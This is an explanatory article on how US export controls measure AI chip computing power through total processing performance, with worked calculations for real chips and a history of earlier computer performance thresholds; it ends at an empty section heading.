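# Total processing performance: how US export controls measure the computing power of AI chips

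## What does an export control on AI chips have to measure?

US export rules rate the computing power of AI chips by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP combines the maximum number of arithmetic operations a chip can do per second with the length of the numbers it operates on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes the export control rules, adopted the measure in October 2023. Exporters need the US government's permission to ship chips above certain TPP levels to China and a number of other countries. Since 2025, BIS has also used TPP to set limits on total computing power. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many data centres use for AI, has a TPP of about 15,824.

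### What an AI chip does

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which computers store as very large tables of numbers called weights. To process a piece of text, the computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in one table, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and goes on to the next table. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, a step called a multiply-accumulate (MAC) and written D = A × B + C. For example, to combine the inputs 2, 5 and 1 with the weights 0.5, 0.1 and 3, the chip computes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, then 5 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.5, then 1 × 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. These three MACs count as six operations, because each one includes a multiplication and an addition.

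Most of the sums in a table do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on thousands of them at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images, are built this way. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) traces the start of the deep learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training AI systems. It uses "AI chip" only for high-end data-centre chips aimed at AI, roughly the hardware that the export rules are meant to cover.

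A chip holds each number as a string of binary digits, or bits, and the length of that string is called the bit length. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Simulations of airflow or of a nuclear explosion usually need 64 bits, because small rounding errors accumulate over many steps. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers. Developers commonly train them with 16 bits or fewer, and often run the trained networks with 8 or 4.

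A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Multiplying two binary whole numbers works like long multiplication on paper, with a row of partial products for each digit. Two 16-bit numbers give 16 rows of 16, or 256 one-digit products, while two 8-bit numbers give 64. An 8-bit multiplier therefore needs much less circuitry, and a designer can fit more of them into the same area. A connection can also carry twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in the same time. Wiring and memory limit the gain, and as a rule of thumb a chip does about twice as many operations per second each time the bit length halves. A buyer or regulator therefore learns very little from a figure for operations per second without also knowing the bit length.

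### Memory, interconnect and the kind of work

Arithmetic units can only work on numbers that have reached them. A model's weights are stored in DRAM, separate memory chips close to the processor, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) defines "total DRAM bandwidth" as the combined rate, in gigabytes per second, at which data can move between the chip and all of its DRAM, whether the memory is inside the processor's package or outside it.

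A hypothetical language model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits (two bytes) each takes up 140 gigabytes. To produce one word for one user, the chip has to use every weight about once, which takes 70 billion MACs, or 140 billion operations. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion operations per second would finish that arithmetic in about a seventh of a millisecond. If its memory delivers 2,000 gigabytes per second, though, fetching the weights takes 70 milliseconds, or 500 times as long. Operators recover much of the lost time by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each weight it fetches for all of them. Even so, a chip with faster memory can outperform a chip with faster arithmetic on this kind of work.

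Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between one chip and others. In the 2026 rule, BIS defined it as the combined two-way transfer rate over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, excluding links to other chips in the same package. It matters because the largest jobs are split across thousands of chips, which have to exchange results before the next step of the calculation can begin. Sastry and colleagues note that operators usually put these chips together in large data centres to reduce the communication overhead.

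Which resource runs short first depends on the job. In training, developers start with more or less random weights, have the network make predictions on a mass of data, measure the errors and shift every weight slightly to reduce them, repeating the process many times. Sastry and colleagues describe training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. The amount of compute it takes depends on, among other things, the number of weights, the amount of data and how many times developers reuse the data. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but an operator can run many copies of a model for many users, and the total can become very large. Training depends heavily on arithmetic and on the links between chips, while inference depends more on memory, particularly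 when a model writes long answers.

TPP measures a chip's arithmetic and leaves out both bandwidths. This choice is easier to understand given the purpose of the new test, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) described as making sure that the control caught chips for AI training.

### What the controls are for

The current controls on AI chips began in October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. BIS said China was also using supercomputers for calculations in the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI tools to monitor its own citizens. The rule was meant to restrict China's access to the chips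 used for these purposes. A year later, BIS restated this aim and put more weight on frontier AI models, the most capable models of the day, which it said could help with tasks such as automatic target recognition, battlefield awareness and cyber attacks.

One commenter on the 2022 rule doubted that chips were the right target. The commenter told BIS that Chinese military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China, which US controls barely affect, and that China could probably build better ones itself, though more slowly and at a higher cost. BIS agreed that some weapons might not need the most advanced chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design do. It did not respond to the point that China could build better chips itself.

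The controls are aimed at how people use chips, but the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system. Regulators have often dealt with this by considering what the exporter knows about the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that this no longer works well for China because of the Chinese government's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which BIS says is meant to remove the barriers between the defence industry and civilian research and commerce. If neither the exporter nor the US government can tell a civilian sale from a military one, the remaining option is to control the hardware according to what it can do, which a regulator then has to measure.

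### How a US export control works

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to a May 2026 decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, the act authorises the Commerce Department to keep a list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, and to require licences for exporting them. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations.

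Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry for advanced computing chips is 3A090, in which the 3 stands for the electronics category and the A for physical equipment. A related entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips. One commenter asked BIS to exempt computers with only one controlled chip. BIS refused because an exporter could then avoid the control on chips by building them into larger machines.

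Each entry on the list has one or more official reasons for control, which together with the destination determine whether an exporter needs a licence. For 3A090 the main reason is "regional stability", a heading that the eCFR's *Regional stability* section uses for controls that support US foreign policy. In 2022 the regional stability licence requirement applied to shipments to China. In 2023 BIS extended it to many more countries, partly because of reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Under BIS's foreign direct product rules, the requirement can also apply to chips that never pass through the United States, if their makers used certain US technology, software or equipment.

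A licence exception, a standing permission with conditions attached, may lift a licence requirement. In 2023 BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing for some less powerful chips. It lets an exporter ship them to China without a licence if it notifies BIS beforehand.

If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a licence, and officials judge the application under a review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on several conditions. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

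BIS can attach a performance figure at any of these steps. TPP helps determine whether 3A090 covers a chip, whether an exception is available and which review policy applies. TPP can also be used in end-use controls, which depend on what the buyer will do with an item. BIS issued an end-use control for data centres in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters anywhere in the world now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

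### Why the number has to come from a data sheet

For most products the exporter, not BIS, works out the classification, and a mistake can bring civil or criminal penalties. A company therefore needs to know before the first sale whether its chip falls under an entry, and an official who checks later needs to reach the same answer. This favours a measure that can be calculated from the chip's published specifications. Testing how fast the chip trains a real AI model would be closer to what BIS cares about, but the result would depend on the model, the software and the number of chips in the cluster. A software update could even raise a chip's result above the threshold after the sale.

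The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) faced the same choice in 2006, when it replaced an earlier performance measure for whole computers. That year's rule, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, reviews the alternatives proposed since 1999, which included counting processors and more rigorous formulas that took in memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or both. BIS rejected them all because they raised problems of definition or required even more of the manufacturers' confidential data than the old formula did. It chose peak arithmetic performance, which it could base on existing industry standards. This partly explains why a measure as narrow as TPP looked natural to the agency in 2023, but the argument against including bandwidth has weakened since, because BIS defined both kinds in a few short notes in its January 2026 rule.

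Even peak arithmetic has to be defined carefully. The 2022 rule counted trillions of "operations" per second without defining an operation, and a commenter pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and introduced TPP, which it said had "clear, objective criteria". Sastry and colleagues say one advantage of regulating computing power is that it "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". The 2022 episode suggests that this is true only after someone has defined exactly what to count.

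### One chip or a total

A rule can use a performance number to decide whether a particular chip is controlled, or to limit the total computing power that a buyer, a shipment or a data centre may have. BIS made this distinction in 2023, when a commenter asked how the new chip entry, 3A090, fitted with an older one for computers. BIS answered that 3A090 applies to a single chip, while the older measure describes the combined performance of many.

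The January 2026 rule applies TPP both to individual chips and to totals. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000, among other conditions, and the aggregate TPP (the sum over all chips) of that product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of the aggregate TPP that US customers have received. The November 2026 rule sets its data-centre limit only as a total, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives as "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'".

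TPP has to be a better measure to limit a total than to sort individual chips. A threshold works tolerably well if TPP ranks chips in about the right order near the line, even if a chip with a TPP of 20,000 is not really twice as useful as one with 10,000. That proportion matters for a total, because fifty chips of 20,000 and a hundred chips of 10,000 both come to a million TPP and count the same towards a limit. Yet the hundred smaller chips may have more memory bandwidth between them, and the fifty larger ones may have less need to exchange data. The difference matters for the November limit, because a data centre may hold several kinds of chip, but hardly for the January 2026 cap, where both sides of the comparison concern the same product and a count of chips would give the same answer.

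## How is total processing performance calculated?

To work out a chip's TPP, a company takes the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations (MACs), in trillions per second, doubles it and multiplies the result by the length in bits of the numbers being multiplied. If the chip has several processing units, the company does this for each one and adds up the results. BIS sets out the rules in Technical Notes to ECCN 3A090. The full entry appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS has since changed some of the licensing rules around the entry, but according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule left the technical parameters for controlled chips as they were. The formula is:

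TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

### What each term means

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of MACs, in trillions per second. A designer can work it out from the number of arithmetic units and the clock speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ordinary arithmetic units in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, called CUDA Cores, do one MAC per clock cycle. Since 2017 Nvidia has also included Tensor Cores, which do many MACs at once. The first version multiplied two 4 × 4 tables of 16-bit numbers and added a third table to the product. Each of the 16 numbers in the result takes four MACs, so one Tensor Core did 64 per cycle. A hypothetical chip with 500 of these cores, running at 1.5 billion cycles per second, could do 64 × 500 × 1.5 billion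 = 48 trillion MACs per second. Its MacTOPS is 48, so its TPP is 2 × 48 × 16 = 1,536.

Only MACs count toward a chip's TPP. Sorting numbers, comparing them or rearranging their bits does not add to it. The 2022 version of the test was less clear about this. Its notes mentioned "bit-manipulation operations", and a commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the phrase could cover any kind of data processing, including what chips in routers and switches do. BIS replied that it had not intended to control telecommunications equipment.

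The notes give a reason only for the factor of 2 in the formula. Data sheets by convention count a MAC as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the figure that the manufacturer advertises as TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or TFLOPS (the same for floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part). A company can therefore usually calculate TPP by multiplying the data-sheet figure by the bit length. Doubling the data-sheet figure again would give a TPP twice as high as it should be. If a manufacturer counted each MAC as one operation, its data-sheet figure would give half the correct TPP, but starting from MacTOPS avoids this error.

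The 2 also gives TPP a physical meaning, though BIS does not mention it. The computation D = A × B + C multiplies two numbers, A and B. If both have the same length, TPP is how many trillions of bits the chip's multipliers can take in per second. This total stays the same if they take in twice as many numbers of half the length.

BIS defines the bit length as "the largest bit-length of the inputs to the multiply operation", so the lengths of C and D don't affect it. To limit rounding errors, chips often keep the running total in a longer format than the numbers they multiply. The first Tensor Cores, for example, could add their 16-bit products to a table of either 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. The bit length is 16 in both cases, and using the length of a 32-bit total instead would double the chip's TPP.

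The last step is to add up the TPPs of the chip's processing units. Suppose a laptop chip has a small GPU and a separate neural processor. The GPU does 10 trillion MACs per second with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 10 × 16 = 320 at 16 bits and 160 at 8 bits. The neural processor does 25 trillion per second and works only with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 25 × 8 = 400. If the company uses the highest TPP for each unit, the chip's total is 720. If it has to use one bit length for the whole chip, the total is at most 160 + 400 = 560. Under the notes, companies calculate a TPP for each unit and then add them, which suggests 720 is correct, but BIS does not say so explicitly.

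BIS does not define "processing unit" either. The commonly cited TPP of Nvidia's A100, 4,992, covers only its Tensor Cores. The A100's CUDA Cores can do another 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second, and counting them separately would add 19.5 × 32 = 624. The usual practice is to use the fastest rate the manufacturer claims for the whole chip, which seems reasonable because Nvidia does not advertise a combined rate for the two kinds of core. But for a chip just below a threshold, the choice of method could determine whether the control applies.

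### The threshold of 4,800, worked both ways

ECCN 3A090 covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, apart from certain exclusions. It also covers some chips with a lower TPP if they have a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies. BIS gives two ways for a chip to reach 4,800. One is to do 600 trillion integer (whole-number) operations per second at 8 bits, which means 300 trillion MACs:

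2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800

The other is to do 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits, which means 150 trillion MACs:

2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800

By the same calculation, a chip would reach the threshold with 1,200 trillion operations per second at 4 bits or 150 trillion at 32 bits. TPP counts integer and floating-point operations of the same bit length equally.

As a rule of thumb, halving the bit length doubles a chip's speed, so the same chip might do 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying each speed, in trillions of operations per second, by its bit length gives a TPP of 4,800 in both cases.

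If BIS had limited only operations per second, at 400 trillion, this chip would have fallen below the limit at 16 bits and above it at 8 bits, and an exporter could have chosen the more convenient figure. Two chips that both do 600 trillion operations per second, one on 4-bit numbers and the other on 16-bit numbers, would also have counted as equal, although their TPPs are 2,400 and 9,600. Counting only 16-bit operations would have avoided these problems, but a chip built solely for 8-bit arithmetic would then have scored zero.

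People make the same mistake when they compare chips over time. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's Jensen Huang, is a claim about how fast GPUs improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise it for mixing peak rates for numbers of different lengths, from 16 bits down to 4, and say that this contributes to an estimate of progress nearly double their own. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, peaks at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and the B200, from its 2024 Blackwell generation, peaks at about 9,000 trillion at 4 bits. The B200's peak rate is 29 times as high, but its TPP is about 7 times as high, at 36,000 compared with 4,992.

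Multiplying by bit length is only an approximation. It counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, but multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about a quarter as many digit products as multiplying two 16-bit numbers. If a chip's designers turned all of that saving into speed, its TPP would be higher at 8 bits than at 16, so BIS also needs a rule for chips whose TPP changes with the format.

### Peak, highest and dense figures

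Under the notes, a company must use the highest theoretically possible rate for MacTOPS, which assumes that every arithmetic unit does useful work in every clock cycle. Real programs run slower, by an amount that depends on the program, because the units often have to wait for data. BIS does not explain in the notes why it chose the peak rate, but unlike a measured speed, it does not depend on software.

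BIS then tells companies to assume that this rate is the highest one the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure", where "annual" is presumably a misprint for "a manual". The advertised maximum can differ from the theoretical one. Suppose the manufacturer of the hypothetical chip with 500 Tensor Cores advertised it at 1.2 billion cycles per second, although it could safely run at 1.5 billion. Its TPP would be about 1,229 at the advertised speed and 1,536 at the higher one. The notes do not settle which figure applies, and this matters more the closer the chip is to a threshold.

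Many chips can multiply numbers of several lengths, so the company has to calculate the TPP for each length and use the highest. On the A100, the Tensor Cores reach 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a TPP of 4,992. The CUDA Cores give a TPP of only 624 at 32 bits, which a company could not use to classify the chip. BIS does not give a reason for this rule, but without it a manufacturer could add a slow mode to a fast chip and classify the chip by the slow mode.

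The last rule concerns sparsity. Many of the weights in a neural network are zero, or so close to zero that developers can set them to zero without much harm. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the running total, so a chip that skips those steps finishes sooner. Nvidia has supported this in its Tensor Cores since 2020, but only at certain bit lengths and, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, only if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. With the inputs 2, 5, 1 and 4 and the weights 0.5, 0, 0 and 3, the full calculation has four MACs. A chip that skips the zeros does only two, 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1 and 4 × 3 + 1 = 13, and gets the same answer. Nvidia's advertised rates "with sparsity" count all four, so they are twice as high as the rates for dense tables, where the chip skips nothing.

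BIS requires the dense figure for chips that can process both dense and sparse tables. This fits the rest of the definition, because the skipped steps are MACs that the chip never does, and the dense rate does not depend on where a particular network's zeros are. The notes do not cover a chip that could process only sparse tables, but this gap is probably harmless for now because such a chip would be of little use for most AI work.

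### The TPP of some real chips

Nvidia's H100 shows how easily the figures go wrong. The H100 comes in several versions, and the fastest, which plugs directly into a server board, has a headline rate of 1,979 TFLOPS at 16 bits (FP16) with sparsity. To get from there to its TPP, a company:

1. halves the headline rate to remove sparsity, which gives 989.5 TFLOPS at FP16;
2. halves it again to count MACs instead of operations, which gives a MacTOPS of 494.75;
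3. applies the formula, which gives 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832.

The more common figure for the H100 is 15,824, which comes from rounding 989.5 down to 989 before multiplying by 16. The difference of 8 is too small to matter for any current threshold. At 8 bits the headline rate is 3,958 TFLOPS with sparsity, or 1,979 without, and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832.

The table shows the same calculation for eight chips, using rounded, commonly cited peak rates for dense matrices. Where a chip comes in several versions, the table uses the fastest.

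| Chip | Peak dense rate (trillions of operations per second) | Bit length | MacTOPS | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 16 | 74 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 16 | 156 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 16 | 165.15 | 5,285 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 16 | 494.5 | 15,824 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 16 | 494.5 | 15,824 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 16 | 653.5 | 20,912 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 16 | 1,125 | 36,000 |
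| Nvidia B300 | 14,000 | 4 | 7,000 | 56,000 |

Some independent figures agree with the table. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million aggregate TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 15,824 TPP each, it would be 758. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that recent changes in export policy cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These ratios match the B300's TPP of 56,000 divided by the H20's 2,368 and the H200's 15,824, which suggests that they compared the same chips.

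Several chips have a total processing performance close to a threshold in the rules. The A100 is 4% above 4,800. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, is 32 below 2,400, the point at which a lower tier of 3A090 begins for chips with a performance density of 1.6 or more. The MI325X is 88 below 21,000, the limit for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, so raising its clock speed by half a per cent would put it over the limit.

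The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of 5,285. BIS excludes chips from 3A090 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4090 therefore stays in the entry, although a licence exception may be available. The figure of 5,285 comes from its Tensor Cores. Its ordinary cores do about 82.6 trillion operations per second at 32 bits, and using that line of the data sheet would wrongly give a TPP of about 2,640. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, some earlier studies of GPU progress left out operations like those of the Tensor Cores or failed to group them with the rest, and some of these studies estimated rates of progress for 16-bit arithmetic 26 to 37 percentage points lower than Del Sozzo and colleagues did.

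Errors also occur when different versions of a chip share a name. The H100 sold as a standard plug-in card runs more slowly than the version in the table and has a TPP of about 12,100, nearly a quarter less. A data centre that reported its plug-in cards at 15,824 each would overstate their total TPP by about 30%.

These errors now affect reporting as well as classification. Greenberg Traurig explain that under the November 2026 rule, exporters may ship advanced chips to US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without the licence it otherwise requires, but must send BIS a monthly report that includes each product's TPP and quantity. A company that used sparse figures in these reports would appear to be shipping twice as much computing power as it was.

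### Chips with fast 4-bit modes

For most chips in the table, the TPP is the same whichever bit length a company starts from. The B200 does about 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 4,500 trillion at 8 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4 bits, and each gives a TPP of 36,000.

The B300, a later chip in the Blackwell generation, is about as fast as the B200 at 8 and 16 bits, but Nvidia raised its 4-bit speed to about 14,000 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is therefore about 36,000 at 8 or 16 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits. Because the highest value counts, its TPP under BIS's rules is 56,000.

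Whether this is the right result depends on how the chip is used. An operator running a finished model in 4-bit numbers benefits from the B300's extra speed. A developer training a model in 16-bit numbers gets no more arithmetic from a B300 than from a B200, yet the B300 uses up 56% more of any limit set in TPP. The limit of 12 million aggregate TPP allows about 333 B200s but only 214 B300s, which together do about a third fewer 16-bit operations per second than the B200s. The rule is cautious about chips with fast short formats, and it gives designers who want to stay below a threshold a reason to leave those formats out.

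Some 4-bit formats store extra scaling data, which makes it less clear what bit length to use in the calculation. Nvidia's Tensor Cores have supported two such formats since 2024, an industry format called MXFP4 and Nvidia's own NVFP4. To make up for the low precision of 4-bit numbers, both store an 8-bit scaling factor for each group of numbers, with 32 numbers per group in MXFP4 and 16 in NVFP4. Each number therefore takes up an average of 4.25 bits in MXFP4 and 4.5 bits in NVFP4. If the storage size counted, the B300's TPP in NVFP4 would be 63,000. Four bits is the better reading, though, because the definition refers to the inputs of the multiplication, and the numbers that enter the multiplier are four bits long, with the scaling applied separately.

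A format's bit length can also be unclear from its name. Nvidia's TensorFloat-32 (TF32) takes in 32-bit numbers, but the Tensor Core rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying them. The A100 does 156 trillion TF32 operations per second, which gives 4,992 when multiplied by a bit length of 32 and 2,964 when multiplied by 19. The A100 also reaches 4,992 at 16 bits, so its TPP is the same either way. The choice of bit length would matter only for a chip that was much faster in TF32 than in its other formats.

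### Mixed formats

Developers sometimes store a model's weights in 4 bits and keep the data passing through the model in 8 bits, so the chip has to multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones. Under BIS's formula, this counts as an 8-bit operation because the larger input sets the bit length.

Using the longer bit length for mixed inputs makes sense for a chip that multiplies them on its 8-bit units, but it can give a surprising result if the chip processes them faster than 8-bit inputs. Suppose a chip does 100 trillion MACs per second when both inputs are 8 bits long, and 200 trillion when either or both are 4 bits long. Its TPP is 2 × 100 × 8 = 1,600 for 8-bit inputs and 2 × 200 × 4 = 1,600 for 4-bit inputs, but 2 × 200 × 8 = 3,200 for mixed inputs. The company would have to classify the chip at 3,200, twice the value for either uniform format.

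Using the shorter input's length would cause a worse problem, because a manufacturer could cut its chip's TPP to a quarter by advertising the peak rate only for operations that pair a 16-bit number with a 4-bit one. Averaging the two lengths would give 2,400 in the example above. This would arguably reflect the hardware's work better, since a 4-bit by 8-bit multiplication needs half the digit products of an 8-bit by 8-bit one, but it would also add a step that companies could get wrong.

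### Packages with several dies

A die is a single piece of silicon. Manufacturers can only make dies up to a certain size, so they build larger chips by putting several dies in one package. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Nvidia moved to this approach with Blackwell, and that it can also save money because a smaller die is less likely to contain a manufacturing defect.

The B200 has two main processing dies, each with a TPP of about 18,000. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rated them separately, each would be below the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review, but the formula adds up all the processing units "on the integrated circuit", which gives 36,000. BIS does not say directly in the Technical Notes that the package counts as a single integrated circuit, but the rest of the entry leaves little doubt that it does. Its definition of performance density adds together the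 areas of all the advanced logic dies, and its rules for chip factories refer to the "final packaged IC".

When GPUs are in separate packages on one circuit board, however, a natural reading of the entry is that a company should calculate the TPP of each GPU separately, even if Nvidia sells two of them under one name. Some Nvidia boards from the 2010s, such as the K80, carried two GPUs that communicated through a relatively slow switch on the board, and Nvidia now sells "superchips" that combine one or two GPUs with an ordinary processor. A board with two GPUs still falls under 4A090 if either GPU is a controlled chip, and both GPUs count toward any aggregate limit.

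### Chips with no fixed arithmetic units

BIS applies the formula to many types of chips, including GPUs, Google-style tensor processing units, vision and text processors, chips that do arithmetic inside their memory, and field-programmable chips, whose circuits the buyer can rearrange after purchase. Field-programmable chips are difficult to rate because the same chip could hold thousands of 8-bit multipliers, a smaller number of 16-bit ones, or none.

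After the 2022 rule, a commenter argued that programmable chips have no inherent ability to calculate, and asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a practical manual on how to work out their theoretical performance. The commenter also suggested using the measures that other control list entries already apply to such chips. BIS considered writing a guide with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, but decided to simplify the text of the entry instead.

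Under the simpler text, two careful engineers could still arrive at different TPPs for the same chip if the manufacturer does not advertise a processing rate. The manufacturer could base the theoretical maximum on the configuration that fits the most multipliers on the chip, but the result would depend on how well its engineers pack them in. When the manufacturer does advertise a rate, the instruction to use the highest one in the brochure gives a clearer answer.

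## How does TPP compare with the Wassenaar threshold and earlier measures?

For about thirty years before BIS began to rate AI chips, US export rules rated whole computers. Officials worried mostly about supercomputers that could help other countries design nuclear weapons. They replaced the rating formula in 2006, partly to stop counting low-precision arithmetic, the kind AI chips mostly do.

### Composite theoretical performance

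Until 2006, export controls used composite theoretical performance (CTP), which rated a computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A company worked out the peak rate of each processor, adjusted it for the length of the numbers, and combined the adjusted rates into a total lower than their sum. The length adjustment multiplied the rate by 1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96), so a 64-bit operation counted as 1, a 32-bit operation as 2/3, a 16-bit operation as 1/2 and an 8-bit operation as 5/12.

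TPP gives operations on short numbers much less weight than CTP did, counting an 8-bit operation as one eighth of a 64-bit one. If a processor does four times as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 64-bit numbers, its TPP is the same at both lengths, but under CTP the 16-bit figure would be twice the 64-bit one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) reprinted CTP's discounts in the rule that replaced the measure for computers. For processors with separate memories, the first counted in full, the 2nd to the 32nd at 75%, the 33rd to the 64th at 60%, the 65th to the 256th at 45% and any others at 30%. A machine with 100 processors of 1,000 MTOPS each would score 1,000 + 31 × 750 + 32 × 600 + 36 × 450 = 59,650 MTOPS. The discounts roughly allowed for the time processors lose when they exchange data. Slow links reduced the score further, but links of 20 megabytes per second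 avoided this reduction, and a gigabit network can carry about six times as much. TPP has no such discounts, so 100 chips always count for 100 times as much as one.

### How the threshold rose

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), traces the limits back to 1992, when the Commerce Department required a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. The department raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, needed no licences, while tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in tier 3, where the limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones.

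The separate limit for civilian buyers caused trouble early on. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre. The US government stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers in 2000, long before it cited military-civil fusion as a reason to control AI chips based on what they can do.

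The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3, and from August 2000 for all buyers there, rose as follows:

| Announced | Limit without an individual licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. The government mainly followed the market. In August 2000, for example, it expected computers with eight ordinary processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available early the next year, and set the limit just above that rating.

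A 1998 law required the president to justify each increase in the limit to Congress, addressing foreign availability, all potential military uses and the effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August 2000 justification discussed only 22 of the 172 known military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of the 172, 47 ran on machines between the old limit of 20,000 and the new limit of 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again reported that the justification for raising the limit, this time to 190,000, focused on the computers' availability.

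It was also hard to say what a given MTOPS threshold protected. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the frequently cited example of the F-22 fighter, which engineers designed using a 958 MTOPS supercomputer. By 2004, most new desktop computers had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. GAO added that an application that had run on a machine with a certain rating did not necessarily need one that powerful.

### The clustering objection

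Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by linking several smaller ones. In 2000 the limit for tier 3 was 28,000 MTOPS, but a Commerce Department advisory committee and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had found that people built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective. Livermore's analysts wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

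The objection had limits. Staff at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people in countries such as China and India knew how to build clusters, but that running one was harder. Without software from a vendor, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. A cluster was therefore less useful, at least for a while, than a supercomputer with the same MTOPS rating.

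Nobody found a good replacement that also dealt with clusters. In 1998 GAO suggested rating each computer at the highest performance to which its owner could expand it, and physically modifying machines sold to tier 3 countries to limit upgrades. The Commerce and Defense Departments studied other options but pursued neither idea. Another proposal was to control the network equipment that links machines, but most of it was cheap and available from other countries. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argued in 2001 that no single parameter could measure the performance of such systems and that the government should drop the controls on computers altogether.

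An AI data centre is also a cluster, so a rule that applies only to single chips has the same weakness as a rule that applied only to single computers. Regulators do have one advantage today, because only a few companies make chips anywhere near the current thresholds, whereas clusters in 2000 were built from ordinary computers that many companies sold.

### Adjusted peak performance

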